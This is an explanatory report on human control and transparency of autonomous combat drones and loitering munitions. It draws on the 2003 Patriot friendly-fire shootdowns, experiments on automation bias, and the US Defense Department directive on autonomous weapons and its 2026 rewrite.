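# Human control and transparency of autonomous combat drones in military doctrine

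## What human control of a combat drone consists of

A combat drone is an aircraft with no crew on board that carries weapons or is itself the weapon. Some, like the American MQ-9 Reaper, have a pilot who flies them from a ground station and decides when to fire. In others, software does some of this, and in a few it can do everything from launch to explosion. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that a person has selected. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), autonomous drones have already killed soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

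Military doctrine is the written guidance armed forces use to plan and fight. In it, the forces that buy autonomous combat drones promise that people will remain responsible for the use of force, and "human control" is the common name for what keeping that promise requires. Many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", meaning real understanding of an attack and influence over it. United States policy uses the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which varies with the weapon and its setting. Transparency is how far operators, the armed force and the public can know what a weapon will do, or why it did what it did. Control depends on transparency, since a commander who launches a drone without being able to predict what it will attack has little control over the attack.

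### One mission, from planning to damage assessment

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft finds enemy tanks in a wood twenty kilometres behind the front, and a brigade wants to destroy them with loitering munitions. These are expendable drones that circle over an area, then dive into a target and explode. Many can reach targets twenty kilometres away. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 types. Those built for use against troops and armour had a range of 5 to 50 kilometres and could stay airborne for between 15 minutes and six hours.

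Human control begins with planning, which involves far more people than the drone's operator. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO narrows a large pool of possible targets step by step. NATO's governing council defines which sets of targets planners may consider. Analysts locate and describe a candidate, and other staff check the quality of the intelligence. A validation review then determines whether the target is lawful and whether an attack would respect the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may fire. When targets appear too late for the full procedure, such as tanks discovered that morning, the brigade applies the same criteria in a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Software already helps with much of this work. Project Maven, an American programme, detects and classifies objects in drone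 video and satellite images. Judging whether a source is credible has proved harder to automate. Sari distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons because it only informs people and does not apply force itself.

At launch, the brigade commander decides where the drones may search, for how long, and what they are to look for. The target can be one identified tank or a category of object, in which case the commander picks the category and the drone finds an object that fits it. The software needs the category described by features that sensors can measure, such as shape, heat pattern, radar signature or speed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls this description a "target profile". A profile only approximates what the commander means by "enemy tank", because sensors can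 measure an object's heat and outline but not its allegiance or use.

People exercise much of their control over the mission through these settings. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, distinguishes controls on the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target, from controls on the environment of use and from human supervision. The commander has to choose the targets and the place before take-off, after which only supervision is left.

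During the search, software can fly the drone along a planned route and scan the ground, or an operator can steer the camera and look. The difference matters when the situation changes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. A person with a working video link can look again and decide whether the drones may hunt for single tanks in the area. Without that link, the software will apply its target profile to whatever it finds, which may include tanks that were never part of the formation the commander approved.

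NATO doctrine then requires the operator to identify the target, which means confirming before firing that the object in view is the validated target. Software can attempt this by matching sensor data against the target profile. In 2023 Bode and Watts judged that most such programs could reliably detect only large and distinctive objects, such as tanks, and that bad weather, cluttered backgrounds and decoys made them perform worse. People are better at understanding context and can notice, for example, that a crew is climbing out with raised hands. But a soldier near the front, with a few seconds of shaky video and a marker already drawn around the target, may accept the marker because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

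The attack itself takes seconds. A person may have to approve it, may only be able to stop it, or may have no part in it. Even when a person has chosen the target, software often steers the drone through its final dive, a function called terminal guidance. Many makers advertise a "wave-off" function that lets the operator break off the dive if, say, a civilian car drives up.

Someone then has to determine what the drone hit and decide whether to send another. Software can also do this in some settings. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980, automatically checks whether it has destroyed an incoming missile. The task is awkward for the brigade because a loitering munition destroys its own camera on impact. The staff must rely on video sent before the strike or on a second drone, and they may have neither if the link failed early.

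### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for human control refers to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, so a drone that has marked a tank keeps circling until the operator agrees. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack after launch.

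Not all writers define these terms the same way. Bode and Watts's scale classes a drone as "on the loop" if its operator approves targets found by software, whereas Just Security treats the human in much the same arrangement as "in the loop". A safer test is what happens if the operator does nothing. The operator is in the loop if the drone then holds its fire, and on the loop at best if it attacks.

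A weapon's category in this scheme depends on how it is set up at the time. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can run a whole mission by themselves. But the operator has to make the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The drones are therefore capable of autonomous operation but semi-autonomous in use, by design and standing procedure. Other weapons openly offer a choice of modes. Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* describes an Israeli munition that can lock on to a radar's emissions and also has a camera through which a person can guide it.

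A failed radio link can also change the category of control without anyone choosing to do so at that moment. Jamming, or radio interference, can cut a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation. If the operator has already selected a tank, the drone may carry on towards it, as earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could do after losing contact. The weapon remains semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, but nobody can call it off any more. If the drone was attacking by itself under supervision, the supervisor can no longer intervene, and a human on the loop has become a human out of the loop. The drone may instead have instructions to break off its attack when it loses contact. The outcome depends on a setting that somebody chose before launch, and that setting deserves as much attention as the button for approving a strike.

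### The Harpy

This capacity dates back to at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli company IAI unveiled the Harpy for use against radar installations, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017). Crews launch it from a canister on land or on a ship. It flies a search pattern until an enemy radar switches on, then homes in on the emission and destroys the radar with a fragmentation warhead, according to iHLS's *The Story of Loitering Munitions*. IAI advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location, and the company's sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

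In the terms used for the tank mission, people decide to launch the Harpy and choose the area and the target category, "radar", and the machine does everything from search to attack. That fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, and Just Security also describes it as "arguably" one. The brochure advertises unmatched success in combat, but Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any force has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode. The Harpy is therefore good evidence that a drone could find and attack a class of targets by itself three decades ago, but weaker evidence of how armed forces have used that ability.

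The Harpy's task was also easier than finding tanks or people, because an air-defence radar emits a distinctive signal and is nearly always a military object. The ICRC finds that armed forces have mostly limited autonomous weapons to targets of this sort (missiles, radars, warships), usually where no civilians are present and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. It is concerned about current efforts to use them against more kinds of target and in more places. Some of the problem remains even for the Harpy, since a radar signal does not show who is near the antenna.

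### Who can know what the drone will do

Transparency means something different to the operator, to the armed force and to the public.

The operator needs a working understanding of the weapon. For the ICRC, this covers the sensors, the target profile and the likely effects in current conditions, including darkness, weather and enemy deception. It compares this with ordinary guided bombs, whose crews need not be engineers but must know whether a bomb steers by satellite signals or by laser, because the enemy can fake the signals or block the laser with smoke. The brigade's operator should likewise know whether a tractor with a hot engine can pass for a tank. Machine learning makes such understanding harder. Bode and Watts describe a "black box" problem, in which an operator can observe what a system did without understanding why. The ICRC argues that using a weapon amounts to "blind firing"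 if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output.

The armed force needs records, which are test results and a legal review before a weapon enters service, and logs, video and damage reports after a mission. Test results describe only the version of the weapon that was tested, so a software update can make them out of date. For this reason, American policy requires new testing when machine learning or anything else changes how a system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the United States Congress. If a drone loses its link and then explodes, the records of its last minutes may be destroyed with it.

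A force can keep excellent records without making any of them public. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior American defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, although Congress now requires a yearly report on their approval and deployment until the end of 2029. Bode and Watts, who used open sources, found that missing data fundamentally limited what they could establish about the quality of human control over loitering munitions. Outsiders often have to rely on descriptions from manufacturers, which have a commercial interest in the weapons.

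### Three duties under the law of war

International humanitarian law governs how wars are fought, including the protection of civilians. Three of its duties apply to every drone attack.

- **Distinction** requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects and to direct attacks only at the former. A drone searching for army trucks must not strike a similar truck in which a family is fleeing.
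- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A commander may have to spare a lone tank because it stands against the wall of a crowded apartment block.
- **Precautions in attack** oblige those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. An operator who sees that the "tank" is a tractor must call off the dive if the drone still allows it.

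Distinction also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A soldier putting down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to raise it, which is one reason the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Lawyers disagree about when someone must carry out these checks if the machine picks the individual target. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, so the commander must be satisfied at that point that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. In its view, only people may make that judgment, and they can make it only if the area, the time and the types of target are narrowly limited. Sari argues instead that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under attack, and that nobody can finish verifying an object before it is found. Part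 of the duty therefore continues after launch, he concludes, and either a person with a link to the weapon or the weapon's own software must carry it out.

If Sari is right, software may end up doing some of the work the law requires, though the ICRC holds that no one may delegate legal judgments to a machine. If the ICRC is right, a good plan can be enough, provided it sets tight limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticize a looser version of that idea, which they attribute to the Netherlands, in which commanders exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They object that it helps little with targets of opportunity and becomes deeply problematic where civilians are present. For a long search over a town, Sari's and the ICRC's readings lead to similar conclusions, because the commander cannot foresee every strike and, without a communications link, no person can check the target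 later.

### Why armed forces want more independence, and why they hold back

Jamming is the most common reason given for making drones autonomous. A drone that needs its operator is useless once the enemy cuts the link, and the Congressional Research Service lists the ability to operate with poor or no communications as the main expected benefit of autonomous weapons. Speed is another reason, especially in defence, where a missile may be seconds away. One person can attentively fly only one drone, or perhaps a few, while Anduril advertises teams of cheap autonomous systems under a single operator. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, add that drone pilots suffer fatigue and mental overload, which slow their reactions and lead to mistakes. Crew safety was a motive for drones from the start. iHLS credits uncrewed aircraft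 with reducing casualties and political risk for Israel's armed forces, and a drone that needs no constant link may extend that safety to operators who would otherwise have to stay near the front. The United States government also argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians.

One reason for restraint is to avoid harming civilians, as in the examples of the tractor and the fleeing family. Another is to avoid friendly fire, in which a force mistakenly attacks its own side. The first American directive on autonomous weapons, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised in November 2012, listed possible causes of "unintended engagements", including software errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys and enemy cyberattacks. Several of these can also cause a commander to lose command of a weapon. If the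 brigade's own infantry reach the wood earlier than planned, the commander will want to recall the drones, but any that are out of contact will keep searching.

The remaining worry is what Zampaglione and colleagues call an accountability gap, in which moral and legal responsibility for an attack no longer coincide. The ICRC holds that people stay accountable for the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out. This becomes difficult in practice in Just Security's example of the scattered tanks. If the swarm pursues the tanks one by one and breaks the law in doing so, it is unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original formation as a target would be held accountable.

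## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of supervision

Armed forces have published little about how soldiers behave when they supervise an autonomous drone in combat, but air defence crews have done a similar job for decades. The Patriot is an American air and missile defence system with a radar, a control station and launchers. Its software classifies objects in the sky and can engage them largely by itself while a crew watches. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles brought down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. British investigators had the wreckage, a flight recorder and witness statements from both countries, and several American inquiries followed. The shootdowns are therefore unusually well-documented cases of people supervising a weapon that identifies its own targets.

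### Two ways to operate a Patriot

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's history of the Patriot system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts after 2003 to make Patriot operators more vigilant. He explains that in semi-automatic mode the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop.

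The Patriot's engineers adapted automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and a radar track is easier to misread. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

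In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic to engage Iraq's Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army came to rely on the automatic setting. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence and urged caution. By his account, his warning had no effect.

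### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply.

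The crew had about one minute to decide. They launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and it struck the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet. Both men on board died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

The British board of inquiry found contributory factors on both sides. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, which its programmers had based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, although the ground crew had checked the equipment before take-off. All coalition aircraft also used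 a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring unit's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken the Patriots' positions into account.

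The crew's training was another factor. The board wrote that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on generic threats and did not teach them to spot false alarms. If the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew formally made this decision. According to the British summary, they launched the missile, but it does not make clear whether the battery would have fired if they had done nothing. They had little basis for challenging the computer. The missing IFF reply looked like separate confirmation of the threat, but the computer already used the absence of a reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew were in effect counting the same evidence twice. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had fired in "perceived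 self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone switched it to "ready". Hawley interprets this as an attempt to add a second check before each engagement.

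On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, south of Baghdad, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two accounts of how this happened differ in important ways.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the air defence command centre, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was the missile's target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary gives no figure for how long the crews had and does not explain how they could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile.

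According to Hawley, the batteries were responding to a false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference, not to White's F/A-18. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and detected White's jet instead.

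The accounts also seem to conflict over discipline. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, while Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both may be true, since a recommendation need not be carried out. Hawley's account of the launch explains more of the facts, though he had predicted such accidents and was writing partly from memory, fourteen years later.

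Either way, the added safeguard failed. If Central Command is right, three groups checked the track and each took the others' mistake as support for its own. If Hawley is right, an officer released the safeguard without realising that this would fire a missile.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, examined the Patriot's record in the whole campaign. It judged the system "a substantial success" as missile defence. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties.

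The board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted mode of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Air defence units could not reliably share and compare what their radars detected, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot's crews had learned to trust its software, and its operating procedures were largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks that never came.

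Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in thirty days, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile that the Patriots engaged. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere. With so many friendly aircraft for each missile, alarms can be unreliable even if the software rarely misidentifies an aircraft. If it had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms and nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong more often than right.

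Besides the loss of aircraft and lives, these errors led to restrictions on the Patriot's use. After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

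### Why watching is hard

An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation had reduced the operators' job to monitoring. People are bad at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens, and an operator who has not been following events closely is slow to notice a fault and even slower to work out what to do. Long runs of correct behaviour by the system make this worse, because checking starts to seem unnecessary. Operators also get less practice at the skill they need in an emergency.

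Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. American air and missile defence already required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it. He thinks developers and commanders often met the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He doubts that even good training would be enough, and says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated weapon.

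This is a serious objection to human-on-the-loop control as a safeguard, but the evidence for it is limited because investigators study disasters. They do not count how often crews rightly trusted the machine or wrongly overruled it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give an example of a crew wrongly overruling the machine. They write that when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Psychologists call the tendency to reject sound machine advice "algorithm aversion". Researchers have turned to experiments to find out how often people err in each direction.

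### Experiments on trusting a machine

The largest such study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), tested 9,016 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, after they answered, they received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

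They changed it 23% of the time. For AI advice, the rate depended on how much people knew about AI from study, use or hearsay. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

Half the advice was designed to be correct, however, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. In practice the participants also averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The study is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often that reliance does harm.

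Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the researchers estimated from their model that cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and civilians about 18%. Cadets also paid more attention to testing, changing their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested.

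Cadets and civilians showed almost the same algorithm aversion, failing to follow correct advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds respectively. These figures probably overstate distrust. Judging by the number of rounds analysed, the researchers seem to have counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which a participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the machine from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

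Two experiments with other armed forces found no sign of excessive trust. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, some of them wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. The other experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real system that recommends military targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part were averse to the software's advice, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral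 damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

These results do not refute Hawley, because the participants were doing a different job from the Patriot crews. The Australian cadets could see the person and what that person was holding, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that they trusted their own eyes. A Patriot crew sees a symbol that the computer has already interpreted. The West Point cadets made their own judgment before they received the machine's, in a survey that took about 12 minutes, whereas someone monitoring a weapon may wait all night for one alarm. Kahn and colleagues also note that their design could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gives no prompt. Failing to stop a weapon that is about to fire by itself is an error of that general kind, and it is the one that matters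 most when a human is on the loop. The experiments give some reason to think that soldiers can judge machine advice sensibly when they have their own information and an active part in the decision, but they provide much less evidence about passive supervision.

### The case for machine speed

Requiring a person to approve every shot would avoid passive supervision, but missile defence often has to act too quickly for that, as Hawley accepts despite his criticism. When many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who insist on approving each interception will be overwhelmed, and some missiles will get through to the people below. A supervisor who intervenes too readily can cause the same failure by not letting the software act as freely as the situation requires.

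The argument that speed requires automation is strong for a salvo of ballistic missiles. It is weaker for Iraq, where nine missiles arrived in a month and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Waiting would have been risky, because if the target had been an anti-radiation missile, it might have killed them. But with a proper link, the crew would have had time to call someone with a better view of the airspace. The Army had let the habit of trusting automation spread from missile salvos to other kinds of engagement.

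The Patriot's design encouraged this. Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement without taking over completely. The improvised standby order added one such point, and the F/A-18 shootdown showed the danger of adding it without making sure that everyone understood its effect.

### What can be repaired

Identification is the most straightforward problem to fix. British commanders recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairing the encrypted IFF mode and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Any of these measures might have saved the Tornado without slowing the Patriot much. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a hostile missile would also have helped, but the Patriot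 might then have missed an unexpected weapon.

The board wanted changes to software and displays, which can give operators information to check an alarm against. It also wanted operators to have more control over major actions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, likewise draw on accidents in air defence, aviation and Tesla cars to argue that training, design and working procedures can all reduce automation bias.

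Training has proved harder to change. The Army began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, and added incidents like those of 2003 to the curriculum. But Hawley found in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved to other posts before they became expert. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system, and he wants developers to test designs with expert operators while the designs can still be changed.

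### From the sky to the ground

Some of this also applies to drones that search for ground targets. An operator who sees only a marker labelled "tank" is about as badly placed to object as the crew that fired on the Tornado, and one who supervises several aircraft has less time to look at each. The same problem with false alarms arises where tractors and lorries greatly outnumber tanks, because software that rarely confuses them may still send a drone after more civilian vehicles than military ones.

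The Patriot repairs apply less well to autonomous drones. A friendly aircraft can carry a transponder that answers a query, and an army can fit its own vehicles with something similar, but a farmer's tractor has no such device. The Patriot's supervisors also sat close to their launchers and could abort a missile in flight, whereas jamming may cut a drone's operator off from the drone completely.

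It is harder to argue that a drone hunting for targets must act faster than a human can decide. A loitering munition is usually in no immediate danger from the tank it is looking for, so it can often wait for an operator's answer or break off the attack. Its deadlines come from a limited battery, a moving target or a failing communications link, and a commander can plan for some of these before launch.

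Analysts cannot use the Patriot's record to estimate how often an autonomous combat drone will make mistakes. The Patriot's software sorted radar tracks by programmed criteria, while many newer drones recognise objects in camera images and will fail in different ways. The camera may also help the supervisor, who can look at a potential target vehicle as long as the picture is clear and the data link works.

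## The United States directive on autonomous weapons and its 2026 rewrite

The United States Department of Defense had no directive on autonomous weapons when its Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. It issued one, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another rewrite within 90 days. That month, committees in both houses of Congress approved defence bills with their own provisions on autonomous weapons.

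The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Even a defence official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026, cited the directive for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule, and it sets out how a weapon that attacks without further human input can be approved. The official may have been describing what American forces do in practice. If so, the practice is stricter than the policy, and the Pentagon could relax it without changing the directive.

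### How the directive classifies weapons

The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the target. The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire and steer the final dive, as long as the operator selects the target. Autonomous weapons include "operator-supervised" ones, which a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage, and ones that nobody can stop. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or munitions that an operator guides manually.

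A weapon's category largely determines whether it needs a "senior review", which is approval by three of the department's highest officials. The examples below apply the directive's rules to weapons like those in the earlier cases.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that attacks only a tank the operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against a missile salvo | Autonomous, supervised | No |
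| Supervised gun on an uncrewed vehicle that shoots down attacking drones | Autonomous, supervised | No |
| Device that jams enemy drones by itself without damaging them | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |
| Loitering munition that searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Sentry gun that fires on people by itself while an operator watches | Autonomous, supervised | Yes |

The exempt weapons that can kill without an operator's approval all work under human supervision, target equipment, and are used for defense. When they defend a base or a crewed vehicle, the attack must also be too fast or too large for people to handle, but this condition doesn't apply when they defend uncrewed vehicles. The sentry gun needs a review because it targets people, but the three officials can approve it.

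### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Every weapon in the table, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. A commander might exercise enough judgment in open desert by choosing the search area and the type of target, while the same weapon used near a town might need someone to look at each target.

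Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. For weapons that need a senior review, the reviewing officials in effect decide, because they must verify that the design meets the standard. For exempt weapons, the decision falls mainly to the armed service buying them.

The Department of Defense directive also sets more concrete design requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a timeframe, area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. The controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing, which actions are theirs to take and how to switch functions off. The technology must also be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel",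 which addresses the black-box problem for the military. The directive does not require the department to tell the public what its audits find.

### Two reviews and a waiver

Suppose a company offers the Army one of the weapons in the table, the loitering munition that searches for any tank of one model. Laboratory work and early experiments need no senior approval. The first review comes before "formal development", which for a major programme begins at a decision point called Milestone B. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

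The second review comes before fielding. For this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief, and the officials need results rather than plans. Testers must have tried the munition under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Lawyers must have finished their review, and engineers must have shown that they can quickly reprogram the software if it does not work as intended. The directive counts any operational use as fielding, even of a prototype, so a unit cannot use an unapproved munition in combat by calling it an experiment.

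Approval covers only the weapon the officials examined. If a new version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures, it may need both reviews again. Commanders also need specific approval to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one.

Any of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the reviews, so the duties to test the weapon, examine its legality and design it to allow human judgment remain in force.

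### What changed in 2023

According to a Breaking Defense comparison of the two versions, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 but placed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The additions included a flowchart of the review process, the department's ethical principles for AI and a permanent working group to advise on reviews. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said the old directive required a review without explaining how to get one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new procedure might look daunting but was meant "to give a green light" to officers and project managers.

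The revision also widened the exemptions. The 2012 version exempted supervised defences against missile salvos, and the 2023 version extended the exemption to networked systems whose weapons are located away from the base they protect. Breaking Defense reads the change as allowing a weapon to keep firing after its remote supervisor loses contact. That reading is open to doubt because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let an operator intervene. The directive does not specify what must happen if jamming prevents the operator from intervening.

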